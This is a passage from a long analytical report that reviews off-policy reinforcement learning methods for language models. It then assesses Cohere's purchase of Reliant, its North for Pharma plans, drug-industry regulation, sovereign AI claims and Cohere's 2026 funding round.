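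Arnal and colleagues, most of them at Meta, worked on the same problem at about the same time and reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They argue that a model has less to learn from another model's failures than from its own, so off-policy training should emphasise right answers. Their method, AsymRE, is naive REINFORCE with the baseline set slightly below the average score. They trained a Llama 8B model on MATH and replaced the old answers only every 250 updates. All seven runs with the baseline at the average collapsed, and lowering it by 0.1 made training stable.

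TOPR did best with the baseline well above the average. When half the answers are right, the average score is 0, and an effective share of 10–20% requires a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8. The results probably differ because AsymRE gives a wrong answer the same weight however improbable it has become, which makes emphasising wrong answers dangerous. TOPR reduces that weight as the answer becomes less probable. The two experiments differed in other ways, including how they set the baseline, but together they suggest that TOPR benefits from reducing the weight.

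*Breaking the Curse of Repulsion* (2026) tested this idea more directly by comparing several ways to weaken the push against wrong answers that the model has moved away from. On a number puzzle, the best method solved 15.7% of problems within eight tries and another solved 13.6%, compared with 14.0% for training on right answers alone. These figures come from only two training runs per method, so the differences may be due to chance.

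Other work supports the complaint that PPO is too cautious with old answers. GRPO, a widely used relative of PPO, has similar limits. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) loosened them greatly, allowing ratios as high as 5, and average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose slightly, from 47.3% to 47.7%, even with fairly fresh answers. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), adding capped importance weights to GRPO improved its results on all five tests when the answers were very old, but the paper's own method did better still on every test.

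Newer methods have also outperformed AsymRE. In *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026), a new method called MinPRO averaged 59.4% on seven mathematics tests, compared with 48.4% for AsymRE and 46.4% for GRPO. MinPRO scored 90.2% on GSM8K, compared with TOPR's 79.6%, but it's impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the method rather than from newer models.

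No one has made training on old answers work as well as training on new ones. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared three common methods, and all three became less accurate when the number of updates per batch of answers rose from 4 to 16. But the drop can be small. In *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026), accuracy fell by 6.0% with one method when training moved further off-policy, but by only 0.8% with the best.

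### From mathematics to medical evidence

A program can score an answer to a mathematics problem by comparing it with the known solution. Some literature review work is almost as easy to score. If an expert has recorded that a trial had 120 patients, a program can check whether the model also extracted 120. TOPR could probably be useful for this kind of work, and reusing answers would save some of the expert's time.

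Many other decisions in a review have no agreed answer. Experienced reviewers may disagree about whether a trial's comparison group fits the question, or whether a flaw in its design is serious. A company could treat past reviewers' decisions as correct, but training would then penalize the model for finding a relevant study that the reviewers missed. It could also use another model to score the decisions. But even in mathematics, the checker trained with TOPR was wrong 29% of the time, and a model trained on its scores would learn some of those mistakes.

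The scores would also need to change. In a mathematics test, all wrong answers are equally bad, but in screening, rejecting a relevant study is much worse than keeping an irrelevant one. TOPR's formula allows different penalties, so a company could score the first mistake −10 and the second −1. Le Roux and colleagues tested only +1 and −1.

Another difficulty is that TOPR requires the probability of each wrong answer under the model that produced it. This is easy to obtain when a company generates the answers itself, as Le Roux and colleagues did in their main experiments, but an answer written by a human analyst has no such probability. They acknowledge that using answers from other sources would raise numerical problems, and leave this for future research. TOPR doesn't need the probability for right answers, so Reliant could have used its experts' correct answers directly, but not their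 mistakes.

No public source shows that Reliant used TOPR in Tabular, or that Cohere uses it in North. It would have been easy for Reliant to try, because Bellemare and Sam Work co-authored both the TOPR paper and the screening test two months later. But they described fine-tuning the screening model on artificial examples, which is different from reinforcement learning. Bellemare writes on his website that he has been extending his earlier ideas to large language models, but he doesn't connect this work to a particular product.

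Anyone can implement TOPR from its published formula in a few lines of code, so Cohere didn't need to buy Reliant to use it. The purchase could give Cohere people who knew how to make such methods work, but it got only some of the people behind TOPR. Bellemare developed the method with Nicolas Le Roux, a researcher at Mila who was consulting for Reliant. They and three others wrote the code and ran the experiments. One of the three was also at Mila, and the paper lists the other two as having done the work at Reliant, which usually means they had left by the time it came out. Bellemare seems to have been the only one of the five still on Reliant's staff.

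## North for Pharma and the case for industry-specific AI

North for Pharma was to be a version of the North platform adapted to drug companies' work. It might come with agents already set up to handle a regulator's questions, and links to the software where drug companies keep their applications.

Vendors use much the same language for several other things. A specialised model, such as Reliant's fine-tuned version of Llama, is only a component. Someone still has to build the software around it, and an industry-specific version of that software can run well on a general-purpose model.

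Cohere's *Crunchbase in North* describes a connector that gives agents access to Crunchbase, an outside database with profiles and funding histories of more than five million companies. A drug company could use the connector to look up biotech startups, but a bank could use it just as well, and North works the same way for both.

In a consulting project, specialists adapt software to one customer's needs. In October 2026, Cohere and PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, announced an alliance for this kind of work. PwC contributes its knowledge of industries and their regulation, and helps customers choose uses for North. A consulting project produces an industry-specific version only if Cohere can resell most of the result to the next customer.

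### How Cohere adapts North to an industry

Cohere began with tools for work that nearly every company does, such as human resources, finance and communications. Pineau told Hemmadi that there was now "a ton of opportunity" in adapting North to particular industries.

Cohere usually starts in an industry with one leading customer, which was RBC in banking and STC Group in telecoms. It learns which tasks people in that industry give to agents, how they word their requests, what data they rely on, and how to connect North to their databases and other software. Then it can sell the adapted version of North to other companies in the industry. Pineau told Hemmadi that "the playbook is the same" for each industry and only the content changes.

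The point of developing a version with one customer is to then sell it to that customer's competitors, and there is some evidence that this works in banking. *Canada joins Nvidia in backing Cohere’s record C$7bn Series E* (Dina, 2026) lists both RBC and its rival TD Bank among Cohere's customers, though TD may have bought something other than the version developed with RBC.

It also means the first customer helps its competitors. A drug company might refuse to do that for work that reveals its research plans. It would probably mind less about routine work such as replying to regulators. That work is similar across companies, and being slightly better at it than a rival matters less.

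Neither Cohere nor Hemmadi named a drug company as the leading customer for North for Pharma. GSK is the obvious candidate because it is by far the largest of Reliant's known customers. But buying Reliant's software is a much smaller commitment than letting Cohere study GSK's work and connect agents to the company's internal systems.

Reliant could partly take the place of a leading customer. Its staff had worked with several drug companies and knew what analysts ask for and which published data they use. They probably knew less about connecting agents to a drug company's own systems, since Tabular mainly worked with public documents. Cohere would still need help from at least one drug company to make those connections.

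### Answering a regulator's question

On its page for drug companies, Cohere offers agents for a much wider range of work than Reliant did. Besides researching literature, they can look into manufacturing faults, prepare for audits, sort reports of side effects, compare versions of a trial plan and trace the causes of drug shortages. Cohere seems to have adapted the page from its page for banks, because the description attached to one picture is still "Banking workflow illustration".

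One task is comparing a regulator's question with the dossier, the evidence a company submits when it applies to sell a drug. For example, a company might propose a shelf life of 36 months for a tablet, and the regulator might ask for a justification because the dossier contains only 24 months of test results.

An employee gives the question to an agent. The agent searches the dossier and the company's earlier letters to the regulator, but only the documents the employee has permission to read. It has to find passages about how the tablet ages even if they never use the words "shelf life". It finds a statistical projection from the 24 months of results and a letter in which the company promised to send later results.

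The agent then checks whether the projection, the letter and the proposed label agree, and drafts a reply with a citation for each claim. It can also write an impact analysis, which here would list the documents the company would have to change if it settled for 24 months. The employee checks the citations and corrects the draft, and a manager approves it. North keeps a record of the sources, the changes and the approval.

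The example is invented, but Cohere advertises all of these functions. Cohere suggests that drug companies start with agents that can only search and analyse, then let them draft documents and take part in approvals as staff come to trust them.

The agent could rely on an outdated document, and a better language model wouldn't fix this. If the company has replaced its stability report and the agent finds the old one, the reply may be wrong even if it is well written and correctly cited. An employee who clicks on the citation will see text that supports the claim. To avoid this, North needs a connection to the company's document system that identifies the current version.

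Specialised knowledge would help prevent other mistakes. A drug's active ingredient usually has a "retest date", after which the manufacturer must test it again before using it, while the finished tablet has an expiry date. A model that confuses the two could cite the wrong tests. Training on expert-checked examples might prevent this, but adding a sentence to the agent's instructions might also work.

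### Whether North for Pharma has been released

Cohere doesn't appear to have released North for Pharma by early December 2026. In May, Cohere wrote that buying Reliant would "accelerate the development" of the product, so it was unfinished then. On its page for drug companies, Cohere sells plain "North" and names no customers.

Cohere released a new version of the whole platform on 5 October. Cohere's *North 2* describes better handling of long tasks, limits on spending, and new ways for agents to store knowledge and instructions. The product menu on Cohere's website at that time didn't include North for Pharma, although it listed life sciences among the industries Cohere served.

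IntuitionLabs, a firm that advises companies on AI, wrote in *Cohere Reliant AI Acquisition* (2026, updated in November) that Cohere had not yet published North for Pharma's features or price, and that nothing was public about how GSK or Kyowa Kirin would use it. The article's summary gives a different impression by referring to the "North for Pharma launch".

Some drug companies may be using an early version privately, as several large organisations did with North before it went on general sale. Cohere may also have decided to drop the separate name and sell drug companies the ordinary platform with suitable agents and instructions added. That would make little difference to customers if the agents worked well.

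Salesforce, a competitor best known for software that manages customer relationships, has publicly gone further. It sells Agentforce for Life Sciences, a set of agents for drug and medical-device companies, and a life-sciences version of its customer software that any company can buy. These products are mostly for dealing with doctors, patients and trial sites, so they overlap only partly with what Cohere announced.

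It is unclear whether Cohere still sells Reliant Tabular. Reliant's website still promoted the software after the acquisition. But Tabular wasn't in Cohere's product menu in October, and Cohere doesn't mention it on its page for drug companies.

Most likely, existing customers kept their access while Cohere moved the useful parts into North. That would be normal after a purchase like this, and it would suit customers as long as North could do the same work. A customer in the middle of a systematic review would want to keep the old software until the review was finished, since switching tools could change which studies the review included.

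### Cohere's argument for buying Reliant

Cohere said that specialised models and products could address "challenges that general-purpose AI cannot", but didn't say what the challenges were. Its case for the purchase seems to rest on four premises:

1. Work in the drug industry has needs that general-purpose AI doesn't meet.
2. Specialised data and training can meet them.
3. Reliant has the data and knows how to do the training.
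4. Buying Reliant is faster than building the same thing.

#### The industry's needs

Drug companies work under unusual rules. Much of their testing and manufacturing falls under GxP, a family of "good practice" rules in which the x stands for a field such as manufacturing or clinical trials. A US rule, 21 CFR Part 11, covers electronic records and signatures. In practice, companies must validate their software, which means documenting evidence that it works as intended. They must also record who did what and when, and review changes before they take effect.

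But these are mostly requirements for the software around a model and for the people using it. Anthropic's *The Enterprise AI Transformation Guide for Life Sciences* covers almost the same list and explains how to meet it with Claude, a general-purpose model. Cohere also cannot meet the requirements for its customers because, as its own page warns, validation still depends on how each customer uses North and on their internal quality processes.

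The rules also apply least to the work Reliant knew best. A survey of rivals' drugs probably doesn't fall under GxP at all. Anthropic recommends literature review as one of three good first projects for a drug company because people can check all the output, which keeps the risk low. So the task at the centre of Reliant's business is one of the easiest places for a general-purpose model to start.

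Accuracy is a better reason to want a specialised model. Outside tests of review software showed that a general-purpose model with simple instructions can miss many relevant studies. A drug company needs better results than that, but a specialised model may not be the only way to get them.

#### Specialised training

Reliant's published tests can't show whether its training helped, because it reported no results for the same agent without the training.

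The outside tests suggest that the setup around a general-purpose model matters a lot. Zabaleta and Lin's open models, with clear selection rules and combined votes, came close to Reliant's screening results on the test sample. GPT-5 Pro, a much more powerful model, missed more than half of the relevant full papers with only simple prompts. In Gartlehner and colleagues' test, Claude with a human checker extracted data about as accurately as people did.

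These tests used different reviews, so some of the difference comes from the difficulty of the topics. None of them ran a general-purpose model and a medical one inside the same software. Specialised training might still improve a system that was already well set up, but the results make it hard to argue that a general-purpose model can't do the job.

Cohere could test fairly easily whether training on Reliant's data improves North. It could run the same agent on several finished reviews, first with its ordinary Command model and then with a version trained on that data, keeping everything else the same. A third run with a leading model from another company would show whether the training helped more than choosing a stronger model. Cohere hasn't announced results from such a test.

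Some of Cohere's decisions suggest that it doesn't expect to make money mainly by having a better model. North 2 lets customers use other companies' models instead of Cohere's. If a drug company would still want North with another company's model, it must be paying mostly for something other than Cohere's model. Cohere has also made its model Command A+ free for anyone to download and modify, as BetaKit's *Cohere releases its most powerful AI model as open source* reported.

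#### What Reliant had

Reliant's published research is good evidence that it had people who could train models. Its data is harder to judge, since Cohere has never described it. Even excellent data on literature reviews would cover only a small part of what Cohere now offers drug companies. Reliant's 5,100 training examples for screening, for example, would be little help to an agent investigating a factory fault.

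Reliant's experience may transfer to other industries better than its data. Bellemare told Hemmadi in 2024 that any industry with a lot of knowledge work would have some "mental menial labour", and Reliant had planned to expand into other data-heavy fields that need high accuracy. Cohere gave Hermann a role covering all its target industries, which suggests that it valued this general skill more than expertise in drugs.

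#### Buying or building

North took 18 months to build, according to Konrad. That is only a rough guide to how long North for Pharma would have taken without Reliant, because Cohere already had the platform and just needed to adapt it. By early December 2026, Cohere had owned Reliant for less than seven months, so the lack of a release doesn't show that buying was slow. If Cohere still hasn't released the product by late 2027, the claim will look much weaker.

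Buying a small company saves the time of recruiting a team and waiting for its members to learn to work together, but it also creates extra work. Reliant's engineers had built their software on Llama and had to move it to a platform they didn't know while supporting existing customers. Cohere released a major new version of that platform only five months after the engineers joined.

According to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic sets out its biopharma ambitions in IPO doc* (2026), Anthropic has hired industry experts, set up a molecular biology laboratory and bought a startup called Coefficient Bio. This supports Cohere's view that a company selling AI to drug companies needs people who understand their work. It also means Cohere can't assume its competitors lack such people.

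### Competition for the same customers

General-purpose models improve quickly, so a specialised model can lose its advantage soon after its developers finish it. Suppose a company spends six months collecting expert-checked examples and training a model that makes half as many mistakes as the best general-purpose one. If the next general-purpose model also halves the mistakes, the advantage is gone. The company can train a newer model on the same examples, which is a good reason for Cohere to want Reliant's data. But the examples will help less each time, because the newer model will already get more of them right.

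The companies behind these models are also selling directly to Cohere's potential customers. By October 2026, Anthropic had signed up nine of the ten largest drug companies, pharmaphorum reported. "Signed up" could mean anything from a trial in one department to use throughout the company, and large companies often buy from several suppliers, so these nine may still be open to Cohere. But many of the employees Cohere wants to reach probably have access to Claude already, so North has to be better than something they are used to.

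Anthropic can also afford to spend far more on the industry. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, although it lost much more than that in the same period. Google joined the competition for healthcare customers in November. *Google Cloud launches Gemini for Healthcare* (pharmaphorum, 2026) described the launch as a challenge to agents from OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic.

IQVIA, which competes with Cohere, already runs clinical trials for drug companies and sells them data, so it has the relationships that Cohere hoped to get from Reliant. *IQVIA Literature AI Platform for Scientific Literature Reviews* (Katevatis, 2026) describes a set of agents that does nearly everything Tabular did and more. One agent refines the question and writes the search terms. Others run the search, screen the studies and extract the data, and the last writes a summary with citations. A person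 can check and correct the work at each stage.

Katevatis, who works for IQVIA, wrote that customers had cut manual screening by more than 90% with 100% recall. Reliant reported nearly the same result in 2025. Katevatis also wrote that IQVIA's specialised agents outperform "generic AI models", but gave no comparison. If both companies' figures are right, Reliant's software was good but not unusual, and a drug company choosing between the two would have to compare price, data and convenience.

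#### Workflow and checking

A defender of industry-specific products can accept nearly all of this and still argue that, if many models are good enough, customers will choose the product that fits best into their work, and that building it takes knowledge of the industry. Woods made a version of this argument to Hemmadi, saying that both Cohere and Reliant sold tools that copied how a customer's employees work, rather than just models, because "otherwise it's hard for anybody to use your product".

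A good example in Anthropic's guide is NovoScribe, a system the Danish drug company Novo Nordisk built to write clinical study reports, which describe how a trial was run and its results. These reports can be hundreds of pages long, and each writer had been finishing an average of 2.3 a year. NovoScribe combines Claude with a search of the company's documents, text that experts have already approved, and details specific to each trial. According to Anthropic, this cut the time per report from more than ten weeks to ten minutes.

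Ten minutes is probably the time needed to produce a draft. People must still be reviewing the reports, since Anthropic also says that the system halved the number of review cycles. Anthropic chose the example to sell Claude and gave no details of how Novo Nordisk measured the improvement. Still, the approved text and the links to trial data are features that an industry-specific version is supposed to provide, and they were useful with a general-purpose model.

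Novo Nordisk built the system itself, with a team of 11, using Claude, which competes with Cohere's models. A drug company that can do this may not need to buy North for Pharma. Other companies have also built products for the industry on Claude. Bluenote sells agents that write regulatory documents, and FutureHouse has four agents for scientific research, including one that searches the literature.

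Smaller drug companies are more likely to want a finished product. Anthropic cites a Deloitte survey in which 72% of healthcare and life-sciences companies planned to deploy agents within two years, but only 28% felt ready to handle the risks and governance. A company in that position might be willing to pay someone else to set up the permissions, records and approval steps. Reliant's known customers included small companies such as OMass and large ones such as GSK, so its staff should know what both kinds need.

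Regulation also makes rapid improvement in general-purpose models less useful to drug companies. To switch models in a process covered by GxP, a company has to assess the change, test the system again and document the results. A supplier that did much of this work for many customers would save each of them a lot of effort, whichever model it used. A slightly worse model in a system the company has already validated could well be the better choice for a year or two.

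This is a stronger case for North for Pharma than the one Cohere made. It relies on knowing how drug companies work and connecting agents to their systems, and hardly depends on general-purpose models being unable to do the job. But it means Reliant's trained model and data matter less to the purchase, and its staff's experience with customers matters more. The lack of a named leading customer also becomes a bigger problem, because Cohere can't learn from published papers how to connect North to a drug company's systems.

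### Cohere's growth

Cohere's total annual recurring revenue, the amount its current subscriptions would bring in over a full year, rose by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, according to Dina. The number of customers increased twentyfold, to 300.

These figures cover every industry Cohere serves, and drug companies are probably a very small part of the total. BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR* put annual recurring revenue at US$240 million in 2025, growing by more than 50% a quarter. If that was the year-end figure, recurring revenue would have been at most US$160 million in September 2025, and growth of 165% would bring it to roughly US$420 million a year later.

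That averages about US$1.4 million per customer. If all five of Reliant's publicly named customers paid that much, which is unlikely for the smaller ones, they would account for less than 2% of the total. Losing all of them or doubling what they pay would hardly change Cohere's growth rate. Reliant was also part of Cohere for less than five months of that year.

The increase in customers is even harder to interpret. A twentyfold rise to 300 means Cohere had only about 15 a year earlier, which seems low for a company with revenue of that size. Cohere may be counting only customers of North, which had just gone on general sale when the period began. If it is counting all customers, the new ones must be paying far less on average than the old ones did.

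To judge Cohere's business with drug companies, an outsider would need to know how many of them pay for North and how many of Reliant's customers renewed their contracts after the sale. The renewals would be especially informative because those customers had already used Reliant's software and could compare it with what Cohere offered them.

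## Sovereign AI and drug companies' data

Cohere also promises drug companies that they can use its agents without giving up control of their data. On its page for the industry, Cohere describes North as "sovereign by design". Gomez wrote in Fortune (2026) that companies and governments can "take full custody of" Cohere's models and run them inside their own secure systems. He also complained that sovereignty is often just branding. It can be hard to tell branding from real sovereignty because people use the word for several things, and a product may offer some of them without the others.

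### Four meanings of "sovereign"

A vendor that calls its AI sovereign may be referring to where the data is stored, who runs the computers, whose law can force someone to hand over the data or cut off the service, or who owns the vendor.

If a German drug company rents computing from an American cloud company with a data centre in Frankfurt, the data stays in Germany but the American company controls it. Under the CLOUD Act, a US law from 2018, American authorities can order the cloud company to disclose data it holds abroad. A legal analysis on Mondaq argues that technical safeguards can't fully solve this, because the problem is where the company is incorporated.

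If the same drug company installs one of Cohere's models on its own servers and disconnects them from the internet (air-gapping), the vendor is still foreign, but it has no data to hand over and no connection through which to interfere. According to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI champion Cohere is standing up the load-bearing walls*, Gomez said Cohere can't see the data going through its models or shut the models off.

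The table adds two other arrangements. S3NS is a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales that sells cloud services in partnership with Google.

| Arrangement | Where the data sits | Who runs the computers | Whose law can reach the data's holder | Who owns the vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American cloud in Frankfurt | Germany | The American company | Germany, EU and US | American company's shareholders |
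| Google's technology through S3NS | France | S3NS | France and EU | Thales (Google supplies the technology) |
| Cohere's model on the drug company's disconnected servers | Germany | The drug company | Germany, EU and anywhere else the drug company operates | Cohere's shareholders, in several countries |
| Meta's Llama on the same servers | Germany | The drug company | The same as for Cohere's model | Meta's shareholders |

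A vendor can also change owners after a customer has chosen it. In May 2026 the Dutch authorities stopped the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider that runs the country's digital identity system (Stan, 2026, *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*). The sale would have given the computers an American owner even if they had stayed where they were.

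The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a proposed law on cloud services for public bodies, separates these meanings into four levels. At level 1, the data and equipment must normally be in the EU. At level 2, the staff must be there too, and a foreign-controlled provider must show that nobody abroad can read the data or disrupt the service. At level 3, the provider must be under EU control, though the Commission can make exceptions for approved countries, which level 4 does not allow.

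The Commission expects about 70% of existing public-sector work to need only level 1, about a fifth to need level 2 and about 1% to need level 4, according to Mondaq. So a law meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology would still leave most of this work open to American companies with European data centres. The law was still a proposal in November, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), and Mondaq doesn't expect it to pass before 2027.

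### The argument for drug companies

Cohere's argument, put as simply as possible, is this:

1. Drug companies hold data that they must not expose.
2. Using an outside AI service exposes it.
3. Private deployment prevents this.
4. So drug companies need a vendor like Cohere.

The first premise is true of some data but not all. The second depends on what "expose" means. A customer that sends text to an outside service has to trust that the vendor will protect the text, keep its employees from reading it and not train models on it without permission. A drug company takes the same kind of risk when it hires an outside laboratory or law firm. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the data and the contract.

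The third premise is mostly right, but "private deployment" at Cohere can mean a private cloud, fully disconnected servers or a mixture of the two. A private cloud on computers rented from an American company keeps the data away from Cohere, but the American company may still be subject to the CLOUD Act. The customer can reduce this risk by encrypting the data and keeping the keys, although the computers normally have to decrypt the text while the model processes it.

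Private deployment also doesn't protect a company from its own mistakes. An agent with badly set permissions could show unpublished trial results to the wrong employee, and a drug company may be worse at securing a server than a large cloud provider is.

The conclusion also requires a fourth premise, that few other vendors offer private deployment or that Cohere does it better. The first question, though, is how far the other three premises apply to the work drug companies do.

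### Three tasks

#### Reviewing published papers

Reliant built Tabular to review published research, the task that gives a drug company the least reason to want sovereign AI. Anyone with a subscription can read the same papers, and competitors would expect a company to review all the trials of a drug it already sells. The company therefore has little to keep secret in such a review and may as well choose the most accurate tool.

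#### Searching for a secret drug programme

A drug company's questions can be confidential even when the papers it searches are public. Suppose a company wants to try one of its abandoned heart drugs on a rare kidney disease. An analyst asks for every trial of similar drugs in that disease, then for the number of patients in Europe, then for side effects in people with weak kidneys. Each question reveals little by itself, but somebody who saw all three could probably work out the plan.

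Private deployment keeps an analyst's questions from the model's vendor, but the search terms still leave the company if the agent sends them to PubMed or a commercial database. The same would happen if an analyst used North's Crunchbase connector to look up startups working on the kidney disease. A fully disconnected server avoids this, but it can't search any outside database.

One solution is to keep a copy of the literature inside the company. The American government lets anyone download PubMed's records, so an agent could search a local copy without revealing its queries to outsiders. But these records contain abstracts rather than full papers, and they omit much of the conference material that drug companies care about. Reliant's index reportedly includes some of that material. If Cohere let customers install a copy of the index and update it regularly, that would be a good reason to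 combine Reliant's product with Cohere's. Cohere doesn't appear to have said whether it will.

The danger is also easy to exaggerate. Drug companies' analysts have typed revealing questions into outside databases for decades, and a vendor that passed them to a competitor would risk losing all its customers. The secret also lasts only a limited time, because patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, and companies generally have to register a trial publicly around the time it starts. Still, a year's head start can be valuable, and keeping the search inside the company costs little if it already has the servers.

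#### Analysing unpublished trial data

The first premise is clearly true here. The records contain patients' medical details. The results can also move a listed company's share price, so a leak a few days before the announcement could allow illegal trading. Reliant's proposed project with Medicus, which involved the company's clinical records, was closer to this task than to an ordinary literature review.

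But not all large drug companies accept the second premise. Novo Nordisk uses Claude to write clinical study reports, which contain trial results. Anthropic doesn't let customers download Claude, so the text must go to computers that Anthropic or a cloud company runs. Novo Nordisk may remove the most sensitive details first, but it evidently decided it could manage the risk without running the model on its own hardware.

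Other companies may be stricter, especially with records that name patients or results that only the trial team has seen. Cohere's argument is strongest for these companies. But handling such data is the task furthest from what most of Reliant's customers were using its software for, which weakens the case for the acquisition.

### Rules on health data and electronic records

#### Data protection

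The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about identifiable people and gives health information extra protection. It hardly affects a review of published papers, and it doesn't protect a secret research plan, which falls under contracts and trade-secret law.

Hospitals usually replace patients' names with codes before sending clinical trial records to a drug company, but the records generally still count as personal data if somebody holds the key linking the codes to the names.

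The GDPR doesn't require a company to keep such data in the EU or to use a European vendor. A company can send the data to a country whose protections the European Commission considers adequate. Canada has had that status for commercial organisations since 2001. For other countries, the company can often use standard contract terms along with extra safeguards. Wherever the data goes, the company needs a legal basis for using it and must keep it secure.

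Private deployment makes compliance simpler. A supplier that handles personal data on a company's behalf is a "processor" and needs a contract setting out what it may do. If Cohere only supplies the software and never has access to the data, it probably isn't a processor, but it could become one as soon as one of its engineers logs in to fix a problem.

#### Quality rules and electronic records

The GxP quality rules, which don't depend on a vendor's nationality, give a drug company a reason to want control over when its software changes, because a new model means testing a regulated process again. A company with its own copy of a model can keep the same version until it is ready to switch. The vendor of an online service decides when to replace its model, though some services let customers stay on an older version, usually only until the vendor retires it.

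The US rule on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, distinguishes between closed and open systems. A system is closed if the people responsible for the records also control access to it. Otherwise it is open, and a drug company using it needs further protection, such as encryption. The company can fairly easily classify a system on its own servers as closed. An outside service can also qualify if the company actually controls access, but the company has to show more to establish this.

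The EU's counterpart for drug manufacturing, Annex 11, requires a formal agreement with any outside supplier that provides or maintains a computer system, and expects the company to assess the supplier's competence. A company that buys from Cohere still has to do this work. Running the model in-house may add to it, since the company then has to show that its servers work properly as well as the software.

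Cohere lists all of these rules on its page for drug companies, but its warning that validation depends on the customer also applies to private deployment. A model that keeps data completely private can still produce a wrong shelf life for a drug, and a regulator would hold the drug company responsible.

### Objections and replies

#### Downloadable models

In the table above, the rows for Llama and Cohere's model differ only in the last column. Once a company has downloaded a model and disconnected it, its developer can't read the data, no matter who the developer is. Reliant built its own software on Llama, so it could already run a model without sending customers' questions to the model's developer, and it didn't need a sovereign vendor to do so.

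Cohere also gives away a strong model, Command A+. BetaKit reported that the company presented it as a secure alternative at a time when open-source AI was becoming concentrated in China. OpenAI and Google have also backed downloadable models by signing an open letter, according to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, although this doesn't commit either company to releasing its best model. Frosst, Cohere's co-founder, wrote that the technology "needs to be controlled by the people who use it", which is a good argument for downloadable models in general.

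Cohere can reply that a customer still needs the software around a downloaded model, and somebody to fix it when it breaks. Customers also depend on the developer for the next version. For example, Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, excluded companies based in the EU. This matters to a drug company planning to use the same supplier for ten years.

The reply is convincing, but it changes the argument. The customer is now paying for North and support, rather than for a kind of control that only Cohere could provide. Another software company could offer the same service with Llama, or even with Command A+ if the licence allows it.

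#### Regional and private hosting by larger companies

American companies offer European data centres, and Google's partnership with Thales goes further by putting a European company in charge. The remaining difference is mostly legal.

For many drug companies, American law isn't much of a reason to avoid an American vendor. A company such as GSK does a lot of business in the United States, so American courts can order it directly to produce its documents. It also has to show the American drug regulator its trial data to sell a drug there. Hosting the data with a Canadian vendor, or on its own servers, changes neither requirement. A smaller company that operates only in Europe has more to gain from avoiding an American vendor.

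Losing access is a more serious worry. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most powerful models. The ban applied even to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. According to Mondaq, Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government later let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again, and that Anthropic announced on 30 June that it was restoring general access to Fable.

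A European data centre wouldn't have helped, because the order concerned the users, not the location of the computers. Frosst said in BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?* that technology from a single country that sometimes cuts off access is "not a foundation you can build on". Cohere reported a "huge number" of enquiries afterwards, but gave no figure and didn't say how many of the enquirers became customers.

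The ban is good evidence for private deployment, but it didn't expose anybody's data, so it doesn't support the argument's second premise. It is weaker evidence for choosing a Canadian vendor, because a copy of Llama on a German company's servers would have kept working as well as a copy of Cohere's model. Canada could also restrict what Cohere sells abroad, which would leave a customer with its old version but no updates. These risks are a reason to keep a working copy of some model, and perhaps to have suppliers in more than one country.

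Cohere bought Reliant 24 days before the ban, so the ban can't have been a reason for the purchase, but it probably made Cohere's existing sales pitch more persuasive.

#### American chips and American investors

Gomez has said that Cohere has "no external dependencies other than chips", but chips are a large exception. Nvidia, an American company, designs most AI chips, and the American government restricts where it can sell them.

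Unlike a ban on an online service, a restriction on chips wouldn't stop a drug company from using the ones it already owns, and Nvidia doesn't see the data that passes through them in normal use. But the company would have trouble expanding or replacing its equipment. Cohere's Command A models are small enough to reduce this problem. Each needs only two graphics chips, although a company with thousands of users would need several copies. Cohere is more exposed than its customers because it needs far more chips to train new models. The European Commission left hardware out of its sovereignty criteria, perhaps because almost no provider could pass otherwise.

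American investors are a smaller concern. Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and Salesforce all own shares in Cohere, but a minority shareholder has no right to see customers' data. Cohere's offices in San Francisco and New York probably matter more, since they could help an American court claim authority over the company. Cohere might then have to hand over data from customers who use its hosted service, but it would have no data to hand over from customers who run the model themselves.

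A drug company worried about exposure gets most of its protection from keeping the model and the data on computers it controls. The vendor's nationality matters mainly for future updates and support, which is the main weakness in calling a vendor "sovereign".

### The October 2026 funding round

On 29 October 2026, Cohere announced the first part of a funding round that it hoped would reach C$7 billion, at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Schwarz Group, the German retailer, led the round with a US$600 million commitment it had made earlier, Dina reported. The new investors were the Canadian government, Bell Ventures and Bullhound Capital. Inovia, Nvidia and Prosperity7, the Saudi oil company Aramco's venture fund, had invested before. Cohere wouldn't say how much money it had secured, though its chief financial officer told Bloomberg that the first part included "most of it".

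Bloomberg gave a valuation of US$20.5 billion, which seems much lower but excludes the roughly US$5 billion in new money that Cohere wanted to raise. Adding the full amount brings the valuation to about US$25.5 billion, or roughly C$35.7 billion.

Canada agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion, which at that valuation would buy about 4.5% of the company. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), Cohere promised in return to stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada and, by 2030, to create at least 1,000 technical jobs and commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure there. It also agreed to fund research partnerships and keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. The government will pay in stages and receive regular reports on Cohere's progress.

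Prime Minister Mark Carney said Canada was investing on a "commercial basis" (Rieger, 2026, *Canada to invest $1.6 billion in AI firm Cohere*). The conditions on jobs and headquarters suggest it also had aims an ordinary investor wouldn't. Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, described such stakes as part of a strategy to stop leading AI companies from leaving the country (Soltys, 2026, *Why Canada invested in Cohere*). The opposition Conservatives asked why the government needed to invest at all and called on it to publish the terms (McIntyre, 2026, *Conservatives challenge Ottawa to justify its $1.6B Cohere investment*).

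#### What the money changes

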